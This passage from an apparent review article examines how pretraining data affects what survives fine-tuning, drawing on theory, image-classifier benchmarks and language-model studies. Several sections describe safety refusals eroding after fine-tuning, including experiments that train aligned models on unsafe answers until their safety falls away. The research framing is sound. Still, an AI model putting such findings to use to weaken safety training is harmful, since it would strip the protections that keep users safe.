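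Post-training can then use only features that are already nonzero, because every update to *s* is multiplied by *s* itself. A feature at zero stays at zero even though the post-training inputs now vary along its direction. The network without early exposure therefore has to improve by raising its inconsistent feature from 0.2 to 5.2, while the network with early exposure raises its specialized feature to 20.

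Fine-tuning then pulls the inconsistent feature back to 0.2. It leaves the specialized feature alone, because the fine-tuning inputs don't vary along its direction. The loss on the post-training task is the sum of the squared gaps between the learned and the required strengths:

| Pretraining | Inconsistent feature, before and after fine-tuning | Specialized feature, before and after | Loss on the post-training task, before and after |
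|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 5.2, then 0.2 | 0, then 0 | 400, then 425 |
| 2% exposure | 0, then 0 | 20, then 20 | 27, then 27 |

The final theorem generalizes this comparison. Fine-tuning raises the loss of the network without early exposure and leaves the loss of the network with early exposure unchanged.

No theorem covers fine-tuning data that do activate the specialized feature, but the update rule shows what would happen. If the inputs vary along its direction by an amount λ, and the new task requires strength *f*, then

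d*s*/d*t* = 4λ*s*(*f* − *s*).

When *f* is also 20, the feature doesn't change. When *f* is 0, the feature erodes at a speed that depends on λ. In the invented case with λ = 0.01, the specialized feature would take about 25 times as long to lose half its strength as the inconsistent feature. Early exposure gives complete protection against updates that never use the feature, partial protection against updates that use it a little, and none against a dataset that directly trains the opposite behavior. Harmful requests paired with compliant answers would activate whatever features a model's refusals depend on, but it's less obvious whether school mathematics does. OLMo 2 became worse at refusing after training on GSM8K, so its refusals must have depended on something that mathematics training changes.

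Breadth has no separate effect in this theory. Adding novels and court rulings to the pretraining data leaves α at zero if none of them shows the behavior. If the data already contain a fixed number of refusals, adding other text lowers α and could push the feature below the threshold.

The theorems' assumptions, as printed, cannot all hold. One requires β to be less than half the gap between an inconsistent feature's strengths in post-training and pretraining, which makes β smaller than the feature's post-training strength. Another requires αβ to exceed the learning threshold, which is possible only if β is larger than that strength. The conflict looks fixable because the final comparison doesn't need the first assumption if post-training gets close enough to its optimum. The invented case omits that assumption.

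The claim that absent features stay absent has a more serious problem, because it treats a tiny weight as exactly zero. During post-training the growth rate is 4β, which in the invented case is 50 times the rate in the mixed pretraining, so a feature with a tiny but nonzero weight would emerge quickly unless post-training ended very soon. The theory also gives the network with early exposure a large advantage before fine-tuning begins, with a loss of 27 against 400. In the main controlled experiment by Feng and colleagues, language models with and without early exposure were almost equal at that point and separated only afterward. The theory explains how early exposure *could* protect a skill, but it doesn't reproduce this later separation from a nearly equal start.

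Some evidence suggests that nonlinear networks also struggle to form representations in later training that pretraining left out. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. In one version, no fact linked a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and the networks formed two separate internal maps. Yang and Park then supplied the missing links in further training. The maps blurred together without merging into one, and in all 25 runs the networks failed to generalize a new task across the two groups of cities. Training a network to copy the internal representations of one that had seen mixed facts did join the maps, so the architecture was capable of forming a single map.

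This experiment measures learning, not retention. The same paper also gives a reason to be careful with theories that predict outcomes directly from data, since identical coverage can evidently produce very different features. Yang and Park trained 278 networks on the version with mixed facts, varying only the random seed. The networks' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on the new task, accuracy across the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

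### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the amount of data instead. They propose that trained models have *elasticity*, meaning that after developers pull a model away from its pretrained behavior, further training lets it return, like a spring.

Ji and colleagues base their argument on the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it by giving short codes to likely continuations. The average code length equals the training loss measured in bits. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences with a probability at every branch. A model of limited size can store only the upper levels of the tree. When it compresses several datasets at once, it stores an average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size.

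The theorem considers a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment, meaning training for safe and helpful behavior) and an even smaller third one that represents later fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one. As the third dataset grows, the compression of the small dataset changes about *k* times as fast as that of the large one. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, *k* is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In their version,

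dataset size × change in fit

is the same for every dataset, so a large dataset has the role of a stiff spring.

They conclude that fine-tuning wears away alignment long before it affects what the model learned in pretraining. The argument applies whether or not the pretrained behavior is desirable. A model pretrained on text full of insults would drift back toward insults, and one pretrained on text full of polite refusals would drift back toward refusing. More pretraining data would protect behaviors typical of that data but make behaviors that developers add later easier to erase.

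The theorem supports this explanation less than it seems to. It assumes the model trained on all three datasets at once, so it doesn't represent the order of training or a return to an earlier state. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish refusals in the pretraining data from the same refusals in post-training. Both are small compared with the rest of the text, and the theorem assigns them the same low stiffness.

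The accompanying text also treats a rise in the theorem's normalized measure as a deterioration, but by definition the measure rises when compression improves. Taken literally, the theorem says that fit improves on both datasets, and faster on the small one. The factor of *k* is unaffected, but the claim that fine-tuning damages alignment doesn't follow. The main limitation that Ji and colleagues name is a different one, their assumption that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution.

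Most of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments. The first tests *resistance*, the idea that moving toward the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on three datasets, saved a checkpoint after each third of the training and collected responses from every checkpoint. Then they trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A pull toward the pretrained model would explain this, but the later checkpoint may also just be relearning, since it has already passed through the earlier one's state.

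The second experiment tests *rebound*, the idea that a model returns faster the further it has moved. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better, fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behavior. The pattern was the same when they trained on negative film reviews first.

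The test that bears most directly on coverage used TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from various points in its pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining lost the added behavior faster, both in a comparison from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and in another from 2 to 3 trillion. Larger models in the Qwen family also lost it faster than smaller ones. This is evidence that more pretraining can make later behaviors less durable. It doesn't establish that dataset size acts as stiffness, because checkpoints from a single run also differ in other ways, including the size of their weights and the stage of the learning-rate schedule. In most of these experiments, the last stage also trained the opposite of the added behavior, which is much harsher than benign fine-tuning.

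*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written do most to trigger the return.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a rival explanation of rebound in which the size of the pretraining data doesn't appear. It splits each change in a model's safety into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current outputs. In the simplest case, the rebound force at a given token is

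−*p*₊ × Σ*q*₊² + *p*₋ × Σ*q*₋².

Here *p*₊ is the probability that the response will turn out safe and *q*₊ is the distribution of the next token among safe responses; *p*₋ and *q*₋ are the same for unsafe ones. The squared probabilities in *q*₊ sum to 1 if all safe responses begin with the same token and to 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. For a model that gives a safe response 90% of the time, the first term is −0.9 in the first case and −0.09 in the second. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should lose it faster than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

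Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit this prediction. The models were first trained on one of four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. When compared at the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, whether the new data were unsafe or were the harmless instructions in Alpaca. The study could not measure the two forces directly, so the evidence for its mechanism is indirect. It shows that variety can make a behavior more durable, but the variety was in the safety data, not in pretraining.

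Another of its results is hard to explain by a pull toward pretraining alone, which would leave no trace of how long a model had first trained on a behavior. Some models had trained on a behavior for longer than others before losing it. After all their scores had fallen back to about the pretrained level, the models with the longer first training relearned the behavior faster.

Elasticity has nonetheless led researchers to try putting good behavior into pretraining, in the hope that models will drift back toward it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites elasticity as a motivation, but its test found no sign of the effect after benign further training.

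### Coverage of reasoning states

We cannot determine from the amount of data which situations a pretrained model can handle. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, address this by representing step-by-step reasoning as a path through a graph. Each point is a state, such as an equation or a logical statement, and states that are simple reformulations of each other form a cluster. Moving within a cluster is routine, while moving to another cluster is a key step. A task consists of a starting state and a correct final cluster, and the model chooses each next state with a learned probability.

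The paper compares two ways of teaching such a model a series of tasks. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on complete worked solutions. In *self-distillation*, the model writes its own attempt and learns to match the probabilities produced by a copy of itself that has been given a hint about the key steps. The hint changes the copy's probabilities only at the few states where those steps begin, so self-distillation updates those states and leaves the routine moves unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning updates every state along the solution.

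Under the theory's assumptions, self-distillation keeps the success rate on old tasks above a guaranteed minimum no matter how many new tasks follow, but supervised fine-tuning can overwrite old tasks. If the inputs of two tasks overlap, supervised fine-tuning eventually removes all probability from the old solution paths that conflict with the new ones. For example, if an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and six conflict with the new task, the bounds leave the model with 40% of its earlier success rate.

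If nearly all the probability lies on a single path, the model keeps almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether that path is among the six. Having many solutions makes the loss more predictable, but it doesn't reduce the average loss when the conflicts fall at random.

The retention theorem for self-distillation assumes that the pretrained model is diverse. From every relevant starting point, the model must have a reasonable chance of reaching each state where a correct key step begins, and it must give every key step a small but nonzero probability.

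Uemura and Suzuki then consider the case where the assumption fails at a single state, the only entrance to some cluster. Suppose the pretrained model reaches that entrance once in a million attempts, and self-distillation uses 100,000 attempts. There is about a 90% chance that training never visits the entrance, in which case the model never learns the key step there. It can still solve the task almost every time from the usual starting point, because other routes lead to the answer, but it almost always fails when started in the cluster beyond the entrance. Ordinary test scores would not show this gap, and the amount of training needed to close it is inversely proportional to how often the pretrained model reaches the entrance.

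This result supports the general idea that diversity in a pretrained model affects what later training can achieve. However, it concerns a skill that the model never acquired in some states, so it does not involve forgetting. To predict retention, the theory would also have to show that more varied pretraining data lead a model to visit more varied states and that behaviors covering more states erode more slowly, but it shows neither.

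It also assumes that tasks with overlapping inputs conflict only in routine moves, never in a key step. This excludes a case that matters for safety, where an old task requires refusing and a new one requires complying in the same state. Uemura and Suzuki tested the main comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, which learned algebra and then probability. Self-distillation preserved the model's algebra, but supervised fine-tuning did not. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, so they don't test the effect of pretraining diversity.

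### Coverage as probability on good responses

The word "coverage" has a different meaning in another theory of how pretraining affects later stages. For Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, it is a property of the model's outputs: whether the model gives enough probability to good responses. They define the *coverage profile* as

Cov*ₙ* = the probability that π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N*,

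where *x* is a random prompt, π is a source of good responses, *y* is a response from that source and π̂ is the model. The profile measures failures, so lower is better. Suppose the source gives a certain proof 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 1,000, which counts as a failure for *N* = 100 but not for *N* = 10,000.

In *Best-of-N* sampling, a model writes *N* responses and a scoring program keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this to work. Many researchers think that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts, needs similar coverage, because a model cannot earn a reward for a response it never produces.

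The usual training loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose a certain response occurs once in 1,000 cases, and a training sample of 500 doesn't include it. A model that matches the sample exactly gives that response zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.001. The main theorem shows more generally that a model trained by next-token prediction can reach good coverage with fewer examples than it needs for a low loss over whole responses. The bound improves as the number of examples and *N* increase, and it doesn't depend explicitly on response length. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

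The theorem covers what a model has learned by the end of pretraining, but not how later updates would change it. It also assumes that good responses already occur in the pretraining data with some minimum probability, which is close to assuming specific exposure.

A behavior can remain well covered in this sense even after it has stopped being useful. If a chat model refuses harmful requests only 5% of the time after fine-tuning, and each attempt is independent, 100 responses to the same request would almost certainly include at least one refusal. Chen and colleagues would therefore count refusals as well covered, but a person who asks once would still get a harmful answer 95% of the time.

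### Predictions for retention

The entries below apply to behaviors that developers want to preserve through later fine-tuning. Some follow from a theory's equations but are not among its stated results.

| Account | More breadth | More amount | Specific exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized features (Feng and colleagues) | No benefit unless the new domains show the behavior; can dilute it | No benefit if the behavior is absent; can dilute a fixed number of examples | Protects if the share is above the threshold and fine-tuning doesn't use the feature |
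| Elasticity (Ji and colleagues) | No prediction | Behaviors added after pretraining erode faster | Protects behavior typical of the pretraining data; the theorem gives no advantage to showing a small set earlier |
| Reasoning states (Uemura and Suzuki) | Helps later learning if it makes the model reach more states; no result on retention | No prediction | Key steps need some initial probability, which exposure could supply |
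| Coverage principle (Chen and colleagues) | No prediction for retention | Improves coverage before post-training; no prediction for retention | Necessary for good coverage; no prediction for retention |

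## Image classifiers pretrained on different data

Small image classifiers take little compute to pretrain, so researchers can build dozens of them and change one property of the data at a time. They have varied breadth more directly in these classifiers than in language models, but their conclusions conflict. Studies from 2021 and 2023 found that more pretraining data helps a fine-tuned classifier handle unfamiliar pictures, and the 2023 study found that more variety adds almost no benefit when the amount of data is fixed. A 2024 benchmark showed that classifiers pretrained on the largest web collections can lose the most in fine-tuning. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

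### Effective robustness

Classifiers usually do worse on pictures from a new source. ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers built a second test set for it, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and almost every model was less accurate on the new set. On a suitable scale, plotting accuracy on the new set against accuracy on the old one gives a straight line, so a model's old score predicts its new one.

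*Effective robustness* is whatever accuracy a model has beyond that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the ordinary set).

Here β is the prediction from the line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, took the measure from a 2020 study led by Rohan Taori. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, their line is

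logit(β) = 0.9225 × logit(*a*) − 0.4896, with logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)),

where *a* is the accuracy on ImageNet. A model with 80% on ImageNet should get 68.8% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.2 percentage points. Values above one point were very rare at the time. Only a handful of the 204 models in Taori's study had any effective robustness at all, and most of those had seen far more data than ImageNet contains.

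Andreassen and colleagues tracked the measure throughout fine-tuning, not only at the end. Most of their models came from Google's Big Transfer family, pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them after every pass through the data. The pretrained models rose well above the line, peaked partway through training and fell back toward the line as training converged. Models that started from random weights never rose far above it.

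The models were still improving while their effective robustness disappeared. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning. The line predicts 57.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is 2.8 points. If it finishes with 80% and 68.8%, its effective robustness is zero, even though its ImageNetV2 accuracy has risen. It has lost its advantage over other models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

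More pretraining data raised the peak. The cleanest evidence comes from models pretrained for the same number of steps on random fractions of JFT. The peak grew with the fraction and then leveled off, perhaps because the models trained for too few steps to benefit from the largest fractions. The peak also rose from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k to JFT, which Andreassen and colleagues attribute to both size and diversity. But size and diversity increase together across these datasets, so the comparison can't show that diversity matters separately.

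A model trained on ImageNet-21k and then on the narrower ordinary ImageNet before CIFAR-10 had a peak about one point lower than a model that went straight from ImageNet-21k to CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak but a lower final accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones.

Whether fine-tuning removes all of a model's effective robustness depends partly on the test set. One large model pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects.

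These results about effective robustness don't show whether a model can still do what it could do before fine-tuning. In one experiment by Andreassen and colleagues, a small network pretrained on ImageNet classified 69% of ImageNet's test images correctly. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, stopped at 92% accuracy on the new task, it classified only 39% of the ImageNet images correctly. With replay of ImageNet pictures during fine-tuning, the figure was 63%. Replay thus prevented most of the forgetting, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without replay.

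The measure has also drawn criticism because its results depend on the choice of ordinary test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Switching the ordinary test set from ImageNet to YFCC reverses the conclusion about which models are more robust. The paper instead predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on both ordinary test sets, which replaces the line with a plane. The problem is milder when all the models finish training on the same data, as in most of the fine-tuning studies, but pretraining still includes pictures that the ordinary test set doesn't represent.

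### Five changes to the pretraining data

The comparison of ImageNet with JFT did not establish which property of a larger collection is responsible for its effect. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) investigated this by pretraining several standard architectures from scratch on altered versions of the data. They then fine-tuned every model on iWildCam, a set of 129,809 photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, labeled with 182 animal species. The ordinary test photographs came from the same cameras on different days, and the shifted ones came from cameras in different places. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

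On this task, models pretrained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher line than models trained only on iWildCam. The experiments show which changes to the pretraining data lower the line for the pretrained models.

| Property changed | Comparison | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Smaller and smaller samples, down to 5,000 images | Falls; 25,000 images still clearly beat no pretraining, but 5,000 do not |
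| Fineness of labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Slightly lower at 232, no lower at 85 or 37, lower again at 17; even 5 beat no pretraining |
| Subject | 600 classes of objects or 400 classes of animals, about 600,000 images each | Roughly the same |
| Variety | Four times as many classes or four times as many images per class, with the total fixed | The same |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 classes, with the total fixed | The same |
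| Source | 150,000 images from ImageNet, iNaturalist, an image generator or computed fractals | The first three are similar; fractals are clearly lower |

The table has six rows because Ramanujan and colleagues treat the two tests of variety as one intervention. They compared having more classes with having more images per class at totals of 60,000 and 300,000 images. They repeated the test of variety within a class on 80,000 images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and got the same result.

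The result for objects and animals is the most surprising, since iWildCam contains only animals. Some object pictures also include an animal, but in a sample where experts labeled everything visible, only 1.1% did, too few to explain the tie. The models pretrained on animals scored slightly higher, but their scores fell on the same line. Pretraining on pictures similar to the new task therefore improved performance slightly but didn't make it less dependent on familiar cameras.

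These tests found no detectable effect of breadth, but they compared fairly broad data with slightly broader data. A hundred classes drawn at random from ImageNet will probably still include animals, tools and food, against many different backgrounds. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that extra variety stops helping once the images and labels are varied enough, and they exclude extreme cases such as a dataset that repeats one picture. The results for FractalDB, a collection of fractal images, fit this suspicion. It has as many classes as ImageNet but nothing that looks like a natural scene, and it was the only one of the four sources that did much worse. At 1.2 million images, generated pictures also began to do slightly worse than real photographs. The generated pictures tend to show one centered object with little clutter, so adding more of them may have added less variety than adding photographs.

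Models pretrained on less data may have done worse partly because their training was shorter. Every pretraining run on a different data source made 90 passes through its data. If the runs on reduced samples did too, a model with 25,000 images made about 2% as many weight updates as one with all of ImageNet. The JFT experiment doesn't have this problem, and more data helped there too, up to a point. In a further test, Ramanujan and colleagues trained models on 10, 50 and 100 million captioned web images for the same total length of training, and found no appreciable difference in robustness when they tested the models without fine-tuning. They suggest that a much larger difference in scale might be necessary to see an effect.

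The advantage of pretraining faded during fine-tuning in Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, but not on iWildCam, where models stayed around the higher line through 12 passes of fine-tuning, with no trend toward or away from it. The advantage was mostly absent on DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object as photographs, sketches, infographics and other styles. For most pairs of styles, models with and without ImageNet pretraining fell on similar lines. The one clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. Merging ImageNet's labels into 232 classes removed essentially the whole benefit in that case, whereas it had made only a slight difference on iWildCam. The ranking of data properties therefore doesn't hold in general, even for robustness.

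More importantly, the study measures robustness on the *new* task. A model that had forgotten every ImageNet class would still score perfectly if it recognized animals in images from unfamiliar cameras. The experiments test whether pretraining helps produce a good wildlife classifier, but they give almost no information about whether the model retains its original ability to classify ImageNet images.

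*The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) reviews a finding that large pretrained networks resist forgetting better than networks trained from scratch, and that their resistance grows with the size of the model and of the pretraining dataset. The paper also notes that a study of language models found more severe forgetting in larger models, and concludes that the question is far from settled.

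### ImageNet-RIB

In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) mainly measured how well a pretrained classifier's robustness survives fine-tuning. They found that large pretraining datasets don't always guarantee robustness afterward. The Robustness Inheritance Benchmark (RIB) is a collection of related datasets, including sketches and artistic renditions, whose classes come from ImageNet. They fine-tuned a pretrained classifier on one of these datasets, tested it on all the others, and repeated this with each dataset as the training set.

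The score compares the classifier with itself before fine-tuning. If *A*₀(*j*) is its original accuracy on dataset *j* and *Aᵢ*(*j*) its accuracy on *j* after fine-tuning on dataset *i*, then the robustness improvement for *i* is

*RIᵢ* = the average of *Aᵢ*(*j*) − *A*₀(*j*) over all *j* other than *i*.

The overall score, mRI, is the average of *RIᵢ* over all *i*. Suppose there were only three datasets: photographs, paintings and sketches. If training on sketches lowered accuracy on photographs from 70% to 64% and raised accuracy on paintings from 60% to 62%, the *RI* for sketches would be (−6 + 2)/2 = −2 points. If the *RI* values for the other two datasets were −5 and −8, the mRI would be −5.

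This measure is much closer to erosion than effective robustness is, because the classifier already has the ability and fine-tuning can only preserve, improve or damage it. It still differs in two ways from the case of a chat model trained on mathematics. First, the training and test sets share classes, so fine-tuning can raise accuracy on the other datasets as well as lower it. Second, mRI measures only the change in score, not the final score or the accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset, so a model could get a good mRI simply by learning little.

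Hwang and colleagues found that the models pretrained on the largest web collections lost the most during fine-tuning, and could end below every other model in the comparison despite starting strong. The largest of these collections, LAION-2B, has about two billion captioned images. This result suggests that broad coverage alone does not protect what a model has learned.

The losses varied widely among the web-trained models, however. Severe collapse occurred in models pretrained on 400 million and on two billion images, but not in one pretrained on 100 million. It also occurred only in models that had learned by *contrastive training*, a method that OpenAI made popular with its model CLIP. One network encodes images and another encodes captions, and training pulls the codes of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Most other classifiers learn from a fixed list of labels. The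 losses were much smaller at a low learning rate. The LAION-2B model still lost more than the others there, but it finished with the highest accuracy.

Given that last result, someone who fine-tunes at the higher learning rate may do better with a model pretrained on less data. The LAION-2B model is the better choice at the lower rate, even though its drop is larger at both rates. Each model's pretraining data were the same at both rates, so a ranking of pretrained models by durability would have to specify how the user intends to fine-tune them.

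### What the learning rate alone can do

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, illustrates how much a learning rate can matter when the pretraining data stay the same. Xia used a CLIP model that gets 61.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, without any training for that task. The model compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a [class name]". Xia then fine-tuned the image network on small datasets and measured how much of that accuracy remained.

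After full fine-tuning on 1,600 satellite pictures from the EuroSAT dataset, the model kept 55.0% of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest of four learning rates and 3.7% at the highest, which was 33 times the lowest. It correctly classified about 34% of the CIFAR-100 pictures in the first case and about 2% in the second.

Differences in how well the runs learned the new task don't explain differences this large in retention. On a texture dataset, one run retained 23.0% of the old accuracy and another retained 86.2%, though both were within two points of the best accuracy on the new task. The fine-tuning method also had a large effect. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on each dataset, using the learning rate that gave each method its best validation accuracy.

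| New task | Method | Accuracy on the new task | Share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Full | 97.2% | 41.2% |
| Satellite pictures | LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Pet breeds | Full | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| Textures | Full | 71.8% | 21.4% |
| Textures | LoRA | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | Full | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8% | 67.2% |

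On pets and textures, LoRA kept about four times as much of the old ability as full fine-tuning, with nearly the same accuracy on the new task. On traffic signs, LoRA also learned much less, which may explain part of its advantage there. Much of the ability could be recovered even after damaging full fine-tuning. When Xia moved the image network's weights halfway back to their pretrained values, retention on the satellite task rose from 43.9% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the satellite pictures was then 94.5%, compared with 97.2% for full fine-tuning in the table.

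In these six-pass runs, models from the CLIP family could go from moderate forgetting to near-total loss within an ordinary range of settings. Every run used a CLIP model, so the results don't show whether these models are more sensitive to the learning rate than classifiers trained on labels. If the best rate differs between pretrained models, a benchmark that uses one rate for all of them will damage some more than necessary. Andreassen and colleagues found that the rise and fall of effective robustness hardly depended on the learning rate, which is another sign that effective robustness and retention behave differently.

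### Confounds in the comparison of collections

The model that did not collapse was pretrained on a set of 100 million images that differs from LAION-2B in content as well as size. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) built this set in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* to stop CLIP models from reading the words printed in a picture instead of recognizing what it shows. About 55% of the images in LAION-2B contain text. Lin and colleagues removed all images in which they detected text, kept only the remaining image-caption pairs with high scores for caption match and visual appeal, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs.

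Removing images that contain text from the training data changes a model even when the number of images stays fixed. In one controlled comparison, Lin and colleagues trained the same architecture on 12 million random image-caption pairs and on 12 million pairs without text in the image. Without fine-tuning, the first model reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet and the second reached 37.0%. The absence of collapse at 100 million images could therefore be due to cleaner data, less data or less variety. Pretraining on a random sample of 100 million pairs from LAION-2B would distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

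The smaller model also started with lower accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that before fine-tuning, their 100-million model scored 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for a model trained on LAION-2B. That gap can make the drops look different even if fine-tuning does similar damage. But it can't explain why a model that started ahead finished last at the higher learning rate, so that reversal must have another cause.

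Contrastive training is an obvious possible cause of the collapse, but it isn't enough by itself, since the 100-million model was trained the same way and did not collapse. Scale may be harmful only in combination with contrastive training. Testing this would require running ImageNet-RIB on classifiers trained on hundreds of millions of labeled images. Andreassen and colleagues used such classifiers, the JFT models, but their study reports effective robustness, not losses on the other ImageNet-RIB datasets. On iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images all fell on the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so contrastive training didn't make them less robust on the new task, though they could still have had large losses elsewhere.

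Another possible confound is the set of classes in the fine-tuning data. Some ImageNet-RIB datasets, such as ImageNet-R, contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) found that fine-tuning a classifier on a subset of its classes lowers accuracy on the absent ones. But when the absent classes are the only options, the model is at least as accurate on them as before. The drop occurs mostly because fine-tuning lowers their scores relative to those of the classes in the subset.

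For example, after fine-tuning on a set that includes dogs but no instruments, a model might score a picture of a violin 5 for violin, 3 for piano and 6 for dog. It answers "dog," although it can still tell a violin from a piano. Adding 2 to the score of every class missing from the fine-tuning data corrects the answer. The paper shows how to estimate a suitable correction from that data alone, and the correction recovers much of the lost accuracy. Similarly, in the earlier language experiments, a network stopped producing French that it could still represent.

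If the tests in ImageNet-RIB let the model choose among all 1,000 classes, part of the measured loss after training on a 200-class set could be a shift of this sort. Users would still get wrong answers, but the shift would be easy to repair. It has no evident reason to be worse for a model pretrained on two billion images than for one pretrained on 100 million, so it may inflate the losses without producing the ranking. Comparing the rankings after training on 200-class sets and on sets with all 1,000 classes would help show whether the shift affects the ranking.

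The size of the fine-tuning set could affect the results in either direction. ImageNet has more than a million training images and iWildCam about 130,000, whereas ImageNet-R has 30,000 and some sets in the benchmark are smaller. A small set leaves more of the model's behavior unconstrained, and in the linear theory of feature distortion, errors appear in the unconstrained part. But at a fixed number of passes, a larger set means more updates, which move the weights further. Comparisons between training sets of different sizes mix these effects, and extra updates may do more harm to a pretrained model that needs few of them.

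### Why the three results are compatible

If a classifier with very broad pretraining were trained hard on wildlife photographs, it might recognize animals at new cameras as well as its ordinary accuracy predicts for a pretrained model, consistent with Ramanujan and colleagues. Its extra robustness over other models might have peaked early in training and then faded, as Andreassen and colleagues observed on ImageNetV2. Its accuracy on sketches of furniture might also have collapsed, as Hwang and colleagues would expect for a large contrastive model at a high learning rate. These results would not contradict each other, because the wildlife scores don't measure accuracy on furniture sketches.

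The controlled tests of variety also used far less data, at most about 600,000 images labeled by people, while the collapse occurred with more than 100 million images and captions from the web. Variety could make no difference at the smaller scale and still help, hurt or make no difference at the larger one. The web comparison can't show which, because its models differ in the amount, variety and curation of their data all at once.

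The image studies refute the idea that pretraining on a larger and broader dataset always protects old behavior, but they don't establish that breadth causes damage. The elasticity theory, in which a large dataset acts like a stiff spring, also has trouble explaining the collapse of the web-trained models, which had the most data behind the abilities they lost. The feature-distortion account fits somewhat better because it allows a rough update to damage good pretrained features, though it doesn't account for dataset size. A decisive experiment would pretrain one architecture with one objective on datasets of equal size but different variety, fine-tune each model over a range of learning rates, and compare accuracy on the old task when the models do equally well on the new one. None of the image studies combined all of these controls.

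## Game-playing agents and robots

Unlike an image classifier, a game-playing agent or robot affects what it sees next, because each action leads to a new situation, or *state*. In reinforcement learning, the agent trains on the states it reaches, so if it can't get out of the first room of a maze, it trains only in that room. The updates can still change how it would behave in later rooms, and nothing corrects any damage until it reaches them.

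Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide the states of a new task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only through the CLOSE ones. They describe two ways in which an agent can lose a skill that it needs in FAR states:

- In the *state coverage gap*, the pretrained agent handles FAR states well but not CLOSE ones. For example, a robot can pick up objects but can't open drawers, and the new task requires it to open a drawer first. While it practices on the drawer, it forgets how to pick things up.
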